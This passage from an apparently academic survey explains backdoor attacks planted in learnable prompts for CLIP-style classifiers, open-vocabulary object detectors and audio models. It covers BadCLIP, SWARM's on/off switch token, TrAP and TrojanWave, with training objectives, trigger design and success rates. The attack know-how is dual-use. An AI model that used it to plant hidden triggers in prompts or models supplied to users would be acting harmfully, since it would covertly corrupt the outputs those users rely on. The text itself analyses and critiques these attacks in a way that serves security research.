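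Bai and colleagues also trained a backdoor with a fixed prompt, keeping their other settings the same. Averaged over the 11 datasets, it succeeded on 95.31% of triggered images from seen classes but only 2.21% of those from unseen classes. With the generator, the rates were 99.52% and 99.02%. Making the prompt depend on the image therefore helps an attacker little on seen classes, but without it the attack almost always fails on unseen ones.

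In the three-dimensional example from the discussion of fixed prompts, the attacker's prompt tilted the text vector of the target class, "cat", towards the trigger's direction and the vector for "dog" away from it. Both tilts were necessary. If "dog" had stayed where the honest prompt put it, its cosine with the triggered dog image would have been 0.940, compared with 0.321 for "cat", and the model would have answered "dog".

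Now suppose the user adds a new class, "horse", at right angles to the others. Training adjusted the shared context vectors to tilt "dog" away from the trigger's direction, but it did not include "horse". If the context vectors leave the text vector for "horse" untilted, a triggered horse image has a cosine of 0.940 with "horse" and 0.321 with "cat", so the model answers correctly. The trigger may also work less well because training fitted its noise to images of the seen classes. The comparison does not separate these two causes.

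A generator can produce quite different context vectors for triggered images than for clean ones, so it can supply a prompt that always makes the model answer "cat", but only when the trigger is present. If that prompt favours "cat" strongly enough, it matters little whether the competing name is "dog", "horse" or a name absent from training. The tight cluster that Jindal and colleagues found fits this explanation, because it means the generator's output is much the same for all triggered images. Bai and colleagues also attribute the result to the generator, but they measured the text vectors only for the target class, so their results do not show how the others move.

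Another experiment by Jindal and colleagues suggests that the attack can work on unseen classes without trained noise. They trained the generator with a constant pattern of random noise, not adjusted to the model. The attack succeeded on 97.65% of triggered images of unseen classes, slightly more than BadCLIP in their tests. However, the pattern was at least ten times as strong as BadCLIP's noise and plainly visible.

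The fixed backdoored prompt also had lower clean accuracy: 76.19% on seen classes, 6.5 points below the 82.69% for a CoOp prompt without a backdoor. A drop is expected if one set of text vectors has to serve two purposes, but the comparison is not exact because the CoOp figure comes from an earlier paper with its own training settings. In most of the BAPLe experiments, fixed prompts lost less than two points, with a stronger trigger and twice as many images per class.

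### Transfer to other datasets and styles

Bai and colleagues tested an attacker who has no data from the buyer's dataset. They trained a generator and trigger on ImageNet and applied both unchanged to the other ten datasets. The attack succeeded on 99.98% of triggered images on average, with 100% on nine datasets and 99.77% on the textures dataset.

These rates are even higher than those for unseen classes within a dataset, probably in part because ImageNet provides 1,000 training classes, whereas half of EuroSAT provides only five. A generator trained to make one class name score higher than hundreds of others is more likely to produce a prompt that favours that name over any competitor.

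The target class again came from the training set, which makes the transfer result less practical than it sounds. ImageNet's first class is the tench, a freshwater fish, so the attack on Food101 counted as successful when the model labelled a dish as a tench. This required "tench" to be on the list of possible labels. A real attacker who did not know the buyer's task would have to guess a class name the buyer would use, which may be feasible for common categories such as "car" or "person" but is harder for specialised ones.

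Buyers also have less reason to use a prompt trained on another dataset. The backdoored generator's clean accuracy on the ten datasets was 65.31%, close to the 65.74% of a CoCoOp generator trained on ImageNet without a backdoor. But hand-written prompts, which need no training or supplier, reached 65.02%. Learned prompts give large gains when the training data come from the user's own task, so the buyers who can gain the most are those who give the supplier their data.

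The same ImageNet generator worked on four altered versions of ImageNet, made up of newly collected photographs, sketches, pictures that often mislead classifiers, and artistic renderings such as cartoons. The attack success rate was at least 99.70% on each and averaged 99.92%. Clean accuracy averaged 59.35%, compared with 59.91% for CoCoOp. The misleading pictures and the artistic renderings each cover only 200 of ImageNet's classes. Neither set includes the tench, the target class, so it again had to be added to the list of possible answers. The new photographs and the sketches cover all 1,000 classes, so the target class is already on the list, which makes them more realistic tests than the other datasets. A supplier could train a backdoored prompt on ordinary photographs, and the backdoor would still work for a user who applied the prompt to drawings.

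Bai and colleagues also found that the attack's success rate stayed above 99% on three datasets when they used 8 or 16 context vectors instead of 4, and when they replaced CLIP's vision transformer with a ResNet-50, an older type of image network. They then retrained the attack on two versions of OpenCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP with different training data, and it succeeded on 98.81% and 99.90% of triggered images of human actions.

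The attack can be adapted from image classification to image-text retrieval, in which the model has to find the text that matches a picture. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, the backdoored model ranked the correct text first for 85.2% of clean images, compared with 85.9% for CoCoOp and 83.0% for hand-written prompts. For triggered images, the attack produced the attacker's chosen result 98.3% of the time.

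### Where the attack is weaker

The backdoored prompt's clean accuracy on unseen classes averaged 69.86%, compared with 74.22% for hand-written prompts. Bai and colleagues call this a limitation of their method, but more than half of the gap exists without any backdoor. Ordinary CoCoOp prompts averaged 71.69% and did worse than hand-written ones on seven of the 11 datasets. A buyer who noticed the shortfall could easily take it for a normal weakness of learnable prompts.

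On some datasets the loss was much larger. Accuracy on unseen breeds in OxfordPets was 84.03%, compared with 97.69% for CoCoOp, and accuracy on textures and on satellite images fell by more than six points each. On aircraft, however, the backdoored prompt appeared to gain eight points. The CoCoOp figures are identical to those Zhou and colleagues published, so they come from different training runs than the backdoored results, and possibly somewhat different settings. Jindal and colleagues' comparison is more direct because they trained both a clean and a backdoored model for each dataset. The table shows clean accuracy on unseen classes, in per cent, for the four datasets with the largest differences.

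| Dataset | CoCoOp, as used by Bai and colleagues | BadCLIP, Bai and colleagues | Clean model, Jindal and colleagues | BadCLIP, Jindal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 97.69 | 84.03 | 96.66 | 92.74 |
| DTD | 56.00 | 49.77 | 50.46 | 43.87 |
| EuroSAT | 60.04 | 53.40 | 47.54 | 47.85 |
| FGVCAircraft | 23.71 | 31.83 | 31.97 | 31.37 |

Only the loss on textures is about the same in both papers. The loss on pets shrank from 13.7 points to 3.9, and both the loss on satellite images and the gain on aircraft disappeared. Jindal and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may have affected their figures too. Still, the results suggest that the backdoor typically lowers accuracy on new classes by one or two points, and occasionally by more, and that the 84.03% for pets is unusually low. A user could detect a loss that large by comparing the supplied prompt with a hand-written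 one, which scores 97.26% on the same breeds.

BadCLIP also requires more computation from the user than a backdoor in a fixed prompt does. A fixed prompt is a few vectors to load, whereas an input-conditioned prompt requires the user to run the supplied network and then the text encoder for every image. This takes so much memory that Zhou and colleagues trained CoCoOp on one image at a time. A user who accepts only fixed prompts avoids BadCLIP but is still vulnerable to the fixed-prompt attack that succeeded on 95.31% of triggered images of seen classes.

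Bai and colleagues also list as a limitation that the attacker needs full access to the frozen model, as in BAPLe. This requirement does not protect users of CLIP, whose weights are public, but it would hinder an attack on a model whose owner keeps it private.

### Another attack with the same name

A different paper at the same conference describes an attack also named BadCLIP. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP: Dual-Embedding Guided Backdoor Attack on Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, put a backdoor into the model's weights by poisoning its training data, without using a learnable prompt. *BadCLIP++* (2026) continues this work on poisoned training data, though its name could suggest a successor to either paper.

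The shared name "BadCLIP" probably causes mistakes in the literature. In BAPLe++, Khan and colleagues credit Liang and colleagues with linking image triggers to prompt embeddings, but that description fits the attack of Bai and colleagues much better. Readers need to know which paper a "BadCLIP" success rate or defence result refers to, because a defence that repairs the model's weights cannot remove a backdoor from a prompt generator.

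## Backdoored prompts in image encoders, object detectors and audio models

BAPLe and BadCLIP both put the trained prompt in front of the class names, so the prompt enters the model through the text encoder and the trigger enters through the image encoder. BadCLIP needed an extra network to pass information about the image to the text encoder. An image-side prompt needs no such network because it passes through the same encoder as the trigger. Even if its trained values are the same for every image, it can affect a triggered image quite differently from a clean one. Researchers tested two forms of image-side prompt in 2023 and 2024, and later attacks extended the idea to object detection and audio.

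### Prompts made of pixels

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, studied the simplest kind of image-side prompt, which consists of pixel values. In most experiments the prompt is a frame 30 pixels wide around the edge of a 224-by-224-pixel image, with 69,840 trained values. The user adds the same frame to every picture and runs the result through the frozen model. Their attack, BadVisualPrompt, trains the frame with a two-part objective like BAPLe's. The main experiments use a small black-and-white patch in the bottom right corner as the trigger, and training does not alter it.

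A frame can carry a backdoor because the network is nonlinear. In a linear network, the picture, the frame and the patch would each add separately to the class scores. The frame would shift every image's scores by the same amount, and the patch would have the same effect whichever frame the user had loaded. In a real network, the frame can change how later layers respond to the patch.

Huang and colleagues attacked three image-only networks and CLIP on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) and EuroSAT (satellite images), poisoning 5% of the training images. The attack success rate was at least 99.5% in all twelve pairings of model and dataset. Clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points in one pairing and by no more than 1.2 in the others. The patch was harmless without the backdoored frame. When they applied it to images with a clean frame, the model gave the target class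 for only 9% to 22% of them. On CIFAR10 the figure was about 10%, as expected if one test image in ten really belonged to the target class.

One frame can hold several backdoors. Huang and colleagues trained frames with three target classes, and an attacker chooses among them by placing the patch at the bottom left, bottom centre or bottom right. The average success rate was above 95% in eleven pairings of model and dataset. It was 78.5% for a ResNet-50 on satellite images, mainly because the attack succeeded only 47% of the time for the target class with the fewest training images.

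The position of the patch matters here, although it did not for BAPLe. The attack succeeded on 99.95% of CIFAR10 images when the patch slightly overlapped the frame, 84% with a 26-pixel gap between them, and 18% with a 54-pixel gap. Clean accuracy hardly changed. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 combines neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only in later layers, which may be why a distant frame has so little influence on the response to the patch. CLIP was the exception, as a patch in the middle of the image still worked.

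Training the patch as well as the frame largely solved this problem for the attacker. With a trained patch in the centre of the image, the success rate was above 90% for three of the four models. For ResNet-50 it was 62%, compared with 27% for the same kind of patch with a clean frame. Giving the triggered images more weight in the objective also raised the success rate, but it substantially reduced clean accuracy.

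### A token that switches the backdoor on

In a vision transformer, the prompt can instead be extra tokens added to the image's patch tokens, as in visual prompt tuning. At each layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of the other tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens' contents. A prompt token can therefore contribute little to the representation of a clean image and a lot to that of a triggered one, even though its trained values are the same for both.

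Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, used this property to build an attack that its operator can turn on and off. Three members of the group also worked on BadCLIP. Their method, SWARM, trains 50 ordinary prompt tokens P and one more, the switch token S. Without S, the model should classify every image correctly, including images with the trigger. With S, it should behave like an ordinary backdoored model. In the notation used for BAPLe, with δ for the noise that forms the trigger, training minimises the average of

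$$\text{switch off:}\quad L\big(h_P(x),\,y\big)+L\big(h_P(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

$$\text{switch on:}\quad L\big(h_{P,S}(x),\,y\big)+L\big(h_{P,S}(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

Each training step first updates P and δ on the upper line, then freezes P and updates S and δ on the lower line. The two lines give the triggered image x + δ different training targets, the correct label y in one mode and the target class t in the other. Only the switch token differs between the modes, so it alone must change the prediction.

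A third term penalises changes that S makes to the features of clean images. It is 100 times the distance between an image's final feature vectors with and without the switch token. Adding this term raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the switch on from 69.8% to 76.4%, the same as with the switch off.

Yang and colleagues tested SWARM on 17 tasks from VTAB-1k, a collection that includes flower photographs, tissue images and computer-generated scenes, with 800 training images per task. The trigger changed no colour value by more than 4 steps, the same limit as in BadCLIP. The table gives averages over the 17 tasks, in per cent.

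| Prompt | Clean images classified correctly | Triggered images classified correctly | Triggered images assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61.48 | – | – |
| SWARM, switch off | 61.50 | 60.82 | – |
| SWARM, switch on | 59.95 | – | 97.90 |

One token of 768 numbers thus changes the answer for nearly all triggered images and lowers clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The upper line of the objective trains the prompt and the trigger so that the trigger is harmless without the switch token. This training worked less well on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, where accuracy with the switch off was 69.2% for clean images and 62.6% for triggered ones.

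Yang and colleagues also retrained four older attacks, adjusting only the prompt tokens. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 59% to 96%, and their clean accuracy from 48% to 55%. The comparison favours SWARM, which trained on as many triggered images as clean ones, whereas the older attacks poisoned 20% of the data. SWARM also learned its trigger, while most of the older attacks used fixed ones. Still, the results show that poisoning methods designed for whole networks can badly damage clean accuracy when only a small prompt is trained.

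The switch is useful only to an attacker who runs the model for the user and can add or remove the switch token at will. Someone who receives the prompt as a file gets a fixed set of tokens that either includes the switch or doesn't. *BadVisualPrompt* and SWARM both leave the large model unchanged, whereas *BadBone* (2026) attacks the backbone model to which users add their visual prompts.

### Prompts in both branches of an object detector

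An object detector has to find every object in an image, draw a box around it and name its class. Open-vocabulary detectors, such as Grounding DINO and GLIP, take the class names from the user as text, so they can look for classes that their training data did not label. Like CLIP, Grounding DINO has an image encoder and a text encoder, but it also has layers that mix image and text features before it compares image regions with class names. The comparison gives each box a confidence score for each class.

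Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, add trained prompts to both the image and text encoders. Their method, TrAP, adds 50 tokens at every layer of the image encoder and uses a CoCoOp-style prompt for the text encoder, with four context vectors before each class name. TrAP trains about 0.2 million values in total, less than a hundredth of the number trained in their fine-tuned versions of the detector.

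The trigger is a small trained patch in the centre of an object. Its height and width are each a tenth of the object's bounding box, so it covers 1% of the box. An image can contain several patched objects, all with the same pattern. The training objective again has a clean part and a triggered part, weighted equally.

Raj and Arora trained prompts for two attacks. In a misclassification attack, the detector should still find the patched object but assign it to the target class. For example, a self-driving car's detector might label a patched motorcycle as a bus. In a disappearance attack, the detector should fail to report patched objects of the target class, so it might overlook a patched bus.

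A patch this small has little effect on the loss at the start of training. TrAP therefore uses patches a fifth of the box's height and width for the first ten passes through the data, then a tenth for the last five. On Vehicles, a dataset of road vehicles, the misclassification attack succeeded on 79% of objects with this schedule and on 75% when the patch was small throughout. When Raj and Arora trained only with the larger patch and tested with the smaller one, the rate was 66%.

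### Why the two branches do different work

Raj and Arora compared TrAP with versions that had prompts in only one branch. They used six small datasets and averaged the results over three training runs. For misclassification, the success rate is the share of objects from other classes that the detector reports as the target class, with a confidence above 0.5 and a box that overlaps the true one enough. They measured clean performance by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector ranks correct boxes above incorrect ones.

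| Dataset | mAP without any trained prompt | Attack success: text prompts only | Attack success: image prompts only | Attack success: both | mAP on clean images: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 61.5 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 64.9 |
| Aquarium | 28.3 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 48.0 |
| Aerial Drone | 15.1 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 46.0 |
| Shellfish | 48.9 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 58.5 |
| Thermal | 54.2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 78.2 |
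| Mushrooms | 65.8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90.2 |

On Vehicles, text prompts alone almost never produced the wrong class, while image prompts alone did so for 64% of objects and both together for 79%. To find out why, Raj and Arora also trained prompts without a backdoor in each branch, which reached an mAP of 66.8 for text and 64.0 for images. They conclude that text prompts are better for adapting the detector to new classes, because the class names enter through the text encoder, and that image prompts are better for linking the trigger to the wrong answer, because the trigger enters through the image encoder.

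With text-only prompts, the attack failed to learn the trigger, as the 0.08 shows, and also cancelled the benefit of training. Adding the backdoor to the training lowered mAP from 66.8 to 61.4, which is no better than the detector's 61.5 without any trained prompt.

BadCLIP trained only a text-side prompt, also conditioned on the image, and succeeded on more than 99% of images. Two differences may explain the contrast. First, BadCLIP's noise covers the whole image, whereas the patch covers 1% of each object's box, and text prompts cannot make the image encoder more sensitive to the patch. Second, a classifier gives one answer for the whole image, while a detector scores many regions against the same class vectors. A text prompt that favoured "bus" throughout the image could also cause the detector to label pieces of road or sky as buses, which the training loss would penalise. Image prompts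 can change the representation of the patched object specifically.

The division of labour does not fully explain why prompts in both branches work best. On Vehicles, the joint prompts had the same clean mAP as the backdoored image-only prompts (64.9), so adding text prompts did not visibly improve adaptation there, but it did raise attack success. BAPLe suggests this may be because text prompts can move the class vectors to where the vectors of triggered objects lie, even if they do little to move the object vectors themselves. Consistent with this, removing the small network that conditions the text prompt on the image lowered the success rate only from 0.79 to 0.73, so fixed text vectors were evidently enough for most of the effect.

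Across the six datasets, joint prompts raised the average success rate from 0.63 for image prompts alone to 0.86. Much of this gain comes from Thermal, a set of heat-camera images on which neither branch alone had a high success rate. TrAP also worked on GLIP, with success rates from 0.84 to 1.00 and a clean mAP above that of the unadapted detector on every dataset.

### Why a disappearance rate of 1.0 can mislead

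For the disappearance attack, Raj and Arora count an object as vanished if the detector doesn't report it with a confidence above 0.5. By this measure, text-only prompts, which failed at misclassification, scored 1.00 on all six datasets, as did image-only prompts. TrAP scored 1.00 on five datasets and 0.90 on the sixth.

The rate does not account for how the detector behaves without the trigger, so if a detector misses all buses anyway, every patched bus counts as a success. Raj and Arora point this out and also report average precision for the target class on clean and triggered images. A working attack should keep it high on clean images and make it low on triggered ones. Each table cell gives the clean figure followed by the triggered one.

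| Dataset | Text prompts only | Image prompts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 78.6 → 78.6 | 84.5 → 3.9 | 83.5 → 6.8 |
| Aquarium | 30.3 → 29.4 | 54.6 → 12.4 | 51.4 → 3.6 |
| Aerial Drone | 17.5 → 17.5 | 31.5 → 18.2 | 39.8 → 35.2 |
| Shellfish | 47.5 → 47.5 | 58.0 → 3.5 | 58.4 → 6.9 |
| Thermal | 55.3 → 55.8 | 63.2 → 59.1 | 63.9 → 24.6 |
| Mushrooms | 61.7 → 78.9 | 78.7 → 8.5 | 80.4 → 26.3 |

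With text-only prompts on Vehicles, the trigger did not change average precision, although the success rate was 1.00. The detector scored 78.6 for a class whose objects had all "vanished", probably because of the confidence threshold. Suppose a detector gives every bus a confidence of 0.4 and every false alarm 0.1, with or without the trigger. Average precision is high because it depends on the order of the boxes, and the buses still come first. But no bus reaches 0.5, so they all count as missing in the success rate. A rate based only on objects that the detector had reported in the clean image would avoid this problem.

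Raj and Arora call a disappearance attack successful if the trigger at least halves average precision and average precision on clean images is higher than the unadapted detector's. By this standard, text-only prompts succeeded on none of the datasets, image-only prompts on four and joint text-and-image prompts on five. Image-only prompts also suppressed detection more strongly than joint prompts on Vehicles, Shellfish and Mushrooms. Joint prompts are clearly better for misclassification, but the evidence that they are better for disappearance comes largely from the Thermal dataset.

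The distinction between ranking and threshold also matters for misclassification. On Mushrooms, the detector reported every patched object as the target class, yet mAP fell only from 90.2 to 82.3. This can happen if the detector also reports the correct class at a lower confidence. A system that acts on the most confident label would then use the wrong class, despite the small drop in mAP.

### Two triggers for audio models

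Audio models can classify sounds the same way CLIP classifies images. *TrojanWave* (Hanif, Agro and colleagues, 2025) attacks one such model, PENGI, through a learnable prompt. Three of its authors had worked on BAPLe, and the approach is similar, with a fixed prompt on the text side.

The main difference is the trigger, which has two parts. A recording x is a waveform, a long series of values between −1 and 1. The model converts it into a spectrogram, a grid that gives the strength of each frequency at each moment. TrojanWave adds noise to the waveform before this conversion and scales the spectrogram after it:

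$$x'=F(x+\delta_{\text{time}})\odot\delta_{\text{spec}}$$

$$\lVert\delta_{\text{time}}\rVert_\infty\le 0.2,\qquad 0.9\le\delta_{\text{spec}}\le 1.1$$

F is the conversion to a spectrogram, and ⊙ multiplies each cell of the spectrogram by its own factor. The noise lasts half as long as the recording and starts at a random position, so the attacker doesn't have to time it exactly. The second trigger covers the whole spectrogram and makes each cell up to 10% stronger or weaker. Hanif and colleagues chose scaling because noise of a fixed strength would drown out quiet parts of the spectrogram and have little effect on loud ones.

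Training adjusts the prompt and both triggers together, with 16 recordings per class and 5% of them poisoned. The smallest tasks, which have four classes, therefore have about three poisoned recordings out of 64. The 11 datasets cover musical instruments and genres, everyday noises, emotions in speech, and other kinds of sound. The table gives the results in per cent, and its last two columns show the success rate when only one trigger was present.

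| Dataset | Clean prompt: accuracy | Backdoored prompt: accuracy | Success, both triggers | Success, waveform only | Success, spectrogram only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Opera | 97.92 | 93.75 | 100.00 | 66.67 | 8.33 |
| CREMA-D | 29.68 | 40.16 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 29.20 |
| ESC50-Actions | 97.50 | 93.75 | 83.33 | 2.78 | 26.39 |
| ESC50 | 96.50 | 95.50 | 88.78 | 58.16 | 10.97 |
| GT-Music-Genre | 77.50 | 71.50 | 92.18 | 15.64 | 51.96 |
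| NS-Instruments | 62.35 | 63.06 | 99.29 | 6.79 | 81.96 |
| RAVDESS | 40.53 | 33.81 | 99.76 | 7.69 | 98.32 |
| SESA | 90.48 | 83.81 | 84.21 | 23.68 | 28.95 |
| TUT2017 | 82.26 | 83.01 | 100.00 | 4.92 | 32.95 |
| UrbanSound8K | 84.37 | 75.84 | 80.35 | 60.70 | 19.97 |
| VocalSound | 79.14 | 73.52 | 97.19 | 80.15 | 37.02 |
| Average | 76.20 | 73.42 | 93.19 | 38.83 | 38.72 |

The attack is effective, but less uniformly than BadCLIP. The success rate is below 90% on four datasets, and clean accuracy falls by six points or more on four. The accuracy figures are rough because Hanif and colleagues used a single random seed. On CREMA-D, a set of emotional speech recordings, the backdoored prompt appears to raise clean accuracy by more than ten points. But a clean prompt scored 29.7% there after 50 passes through the data and 18.5% after 100, so differences of this size can arise without any backdoor.

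On average, each trigger alone succeeds on about 39% of recordings and the two together on 93%, which Hanif and colleagues describe as a strong synergy. They report measuring the single-trigger figures at inference, which suggests that they trained each prompt with both triggers and then left one out of the test. If so, the figures show how much a backdoor trained with both triggers depends on having both, but not how well an attack trained with only one trigger would do.

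FlowMur, an older audio attack that trains noise for the waveform only, is a better guide to that question. When Hanif and colleagues ran it in the same prompt-learning set-up, it succeeded on 88.5% of triggered recordings and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 2.8 for TrojanWave. The second trigger therefore seems to bring a fairly modest improvement. Attacks that used an ordinary whistle as the trigger succeeded about 68% of the time, whether the whistle came at the start or at a random position. Training the trigger thus helps an attacker much more than adding a second one.

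Longer noise made the attack more successful but reduced clean accuracy. Noise that lasted a quarter of the recording left clean accuracy at 76.0%, almost the same as with a clean prompt, but lowered the success rate to 77.0%. Noise over the full recording raised the success rate to 99.3% and reduced clean accuracy to 70.6%. Poisoning a larger share of the recordings had a similar effect. All but a few target classes worked about equally well.

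Hanif and colleagues call the triggers imperceptible based on two calculated measures. The recordings were on average about 30 decibels stronger than the noise, or more than 900 times as powerful. The limit of 0.2 would not have guaranteed this gap. Noise that stayed at the limit for half the recording would be at most 17 decibels weaker than the loudest possible signal, so the trained noise must usually be well below the limit. The measures make it plausible that listeners would overlook the trigger, but a listening test would be stronger evidence, because noise 30 decibels weaker than the recording overall can still be audible in a quiet passage.

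The spectrogram trigger may also be harder to use in practice, because TrojanWave applies it inside the processing chain, after the audio has been converted to a spectrogram. An attacker who could only submit a sound file would have to alter it so that its spectrogram was scaled correctly. One who played the sound in a room would also have to deal with echoes and background noise.

The paper's attack leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but training the prompt and the triggers normally requires a copy of the model, as in BAPLe and BadCLIP. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the attack as working without access to the parameters.

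### Generative models

All these attacks make a model choose a wrong class or overlook an object. Many current multimodal models instead generate text about an image or a sound, and an attacker might want them to produce a particular sentence. A limited literature search found no attack on such a model that places the backdoor only in a learnable prompt. Hanif and colleagues note that they did not explore generative audio models.

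Researchers have put backdoors into generative models in other ways. Lyu's *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents two attacks that don't need the original training data. Both target models that describe images or answer questions about them. The attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) alters the image encoder so that any language model built on it describes a triggered image as something else. The paper's survey of earlier attacks lists changes to the language model and to the layer that connects it to the image encoder.

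The closest parallel to a prompt backdoor is *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024). It attacks OpenFlamingo, a model that generates text from a mixture of images and text. The image encoder and language model stayed frozen, and training changed only the modules that connect them. These modules are part of the model's weights and are much larger than a typical prompt. The attacker knew the image encoder and supplied 116 poisoned examples, but did not control the training.

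Liang and colleagues faced the same problem as BAPLe. An ordinary patch barely changes the features that a frozen image encoder produces, so the connecting modules would have to produce two different texts from almost the same input. The team therefore trained the trigger beforehand to move each image's features away from their clean values and to cluster the features of triggered images together. With this trigger, the model produced the attacker's text in 99.82% of cases.

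This result makes a prompt-only attack on a generative model plausible, because it shows that an attack can succeed without changing the large frozen parts. It does not show how well a prompt-only attack would work. A learnable prompt has far fewer adjustable values than the connecting modules, and it would have to steer a whole sequence of words without changing the model's other answers.

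## How much of the attack lies in the prompt and how much in the trigger

Most of the attacks described so far train a prompt and a trigger together, and researchers report how often the two succeed together. That figure doesn't show which of them changed the model's answer. A trigger made of noise trained through a frozen encoder might mislead the model just as well with a clean prompt. In that case the attacker wouldn't need a backdoor, and refusing prompts from strangers wouldn't make a user any safer.

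### Noise that misleads an untouched model

A universal adversarial perturbation is one pattern that makes a model give wrong answers on most of the inputs that contain it. The attacker leaves the model alone and searches only for the pattern. If the wrong answer has to be a particular class t, the attacker looks for the noise δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L\big(h(x+\delta),\,t\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

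*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard formulation for universal perturbations. It closely matches the second half of the objective in BAPLe and BadCLIP, except that the attacker cannot alter the model h, so training adjusts only the noise. Anyone who trains a backdoored prompt with a learned trigger is therefore also searching for a universal perturbation, with the prompt's help.

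Such perturbations can be very effective. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents perturbations that work against CLIP and carry over to other data, models and tasks. Xu and colleagues used CLIP to make noise to attack classifiers they had no access to. They added the noise to public images and trained it so that the resulting shift in CLIP's image vectors pointed from the text vector of the image's real class towards that of the target class. Across 85 classifiers, the success rate reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10, 92.1% on Caltech101 and 85.1% on ImageNet.

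These are the best results for each dataset, not averages, and they come from classifiers other than CLIP. A fair comparison with prompt attacks would also need the same limit on the noise. Still, the attacker in BAPLe or BadCLIP has an easier task in one respect, because they train the noise on the model that the user will run. A success rate above 90% therefore does not by itself show that the prompt contains a backdoor.

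The word "backdoor" also doesn't indicate whether an attack changes the prompt or only the input. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes an earlier attack, AnyDoor, as a "test-time backdoor", although it only adds adversarial perturbations to the input while the model is in use.

### Two prompts, two kinds of input

To separate the prompt's effect from the trigger's, a researcher has to test a clean prompt and a backdoored one, each on inputs with and without the trigger. The measure in each of the four cases is the share of inputs that the model assigns to the target class, excluding inputs that belong to that class.

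| | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt | a | b |
| Infected prompt | c | d |

The published attack success rate, d, is measured with both the infected prompt and the trigger. If the rate with a clean prompt and the trigger (b) is about as high, the trigger is a universal perturbation and the infected prompt adds nothing. If b is no higher than the rate with a clean prompt and no trigger (a), the trigger is harmless without the infected prompt, so the backdoor is in the prompt. For values of b in between, d − b measures the prompt's contribution. A high rate with the infected prompt and no trigger (c) would mean that the prompt favours the target class by itself.

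In the two-dimensional example with dogs at 90° and cats at 0°, a trigger that turns a dog image by 20° changes the answer only with the backdoored prompt, while one that turns it by 50° changes the answer with either prompt. The attack success rate for a typical dog is 100% with both triggers, so only b distinguishes the two triggers.

Researchers can measure b in two ways. The first is to test the attacker's own trigger with an honest prompt, which shows whether that trigger depends on the infected prompt. But the attacker did not train the trigger to work with an honest prompt, so a low b does not prove that the attacker needed a backdoor. To test that, researchers would have to train a new trigger against the honest prompt, under the same noise limit, and see how close the result comes to d.

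Testing the triggers on a clean model takes little effort, and some researchers do it. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoor in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and tests the triggers on a clean copy. The clean model produced the attacker's result for 0.67% to 2.00% of inputs with three types of trigger, but for 43.33% with a fourth. The fourth is probably an unaltered trigger image, which a clean model should describe correctly anyway.

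Among the prompt attacks, Huang and colleagues' pixel frames have the clearest control. Their untrained patch had little effect with a clean frame, so nearly all of that attack lies in the prompt. Their trained patch, placed in the centre of the image, misled ResNet-50 fairly often with a clean frame and more often with a backdoored one, so both the trigger and the prompt contribute to that attack.

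### Triggers that nobody trained

Another way to isolate the prompt's effect is to use a trigger that was not fitted to the model. In their BAPLe experiments, Hanif and colleagues used triggers from three older attacks and trained only the prompt. BadNets pastes a small noisy patch onto the image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and FIBA changes its frequency content, which alters the contrast. The table gives the success rates averaged over all target classes, as Khan and colleagues reprint them.

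| Model and dataset | BadNets | WaNet | FIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 0.510 | 0.470 | 0.511 |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 0.373 | 0.319 | 0.360 |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 0.284 | 0.266 | 0.292 |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 0.975 | 0.599 | 0.729 |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 0.942 | 0.510 | 0.614 |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 1.000 | 0.599 | 0.722 |
| PLIP, Kather | 0.601 | 0.243 | 0.303 |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 0.748 | 0.591 | 0.615 |
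| PLIP, DigestPath | 0.623 | 0.405 | 0.553 |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.174 |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 0.757 | 0.427 | 0.597 |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 0.518 | 0.492 | 0.547 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

These success rates are averages over target classes, which limits how much of them the trigger could produce alone. With a clean prompt, the model gives a triggered image the same answer whichever class the attacker is targeting. Kather has nine classes, and each image is tested against the eight that are not its own, so it can count as a success for at most one of them. If the classes are equally common and the trigger is the same for every target, the average with a clean prompt cannot exceed one in eight, or 0.125. The BadNets patch reached 0.601 with PLIP, so most of that success must come from the prompt. With QuiltNet it reached 0.151, most of which the trigger alone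 could explain.

The same reasoning shows that the attacks on BioMedCLIP, where the patch succeeded on 94% to 100% of images, are real prompt backdoors. With three or more equally common classes, a prompt without a backdoor could not give an average success rate above 0.5. With two classes, it could exceed 0.5 only if the patch made the model assign most images of each class to the other, which is hard to imagine for a pattern that nobody fitted to the model.

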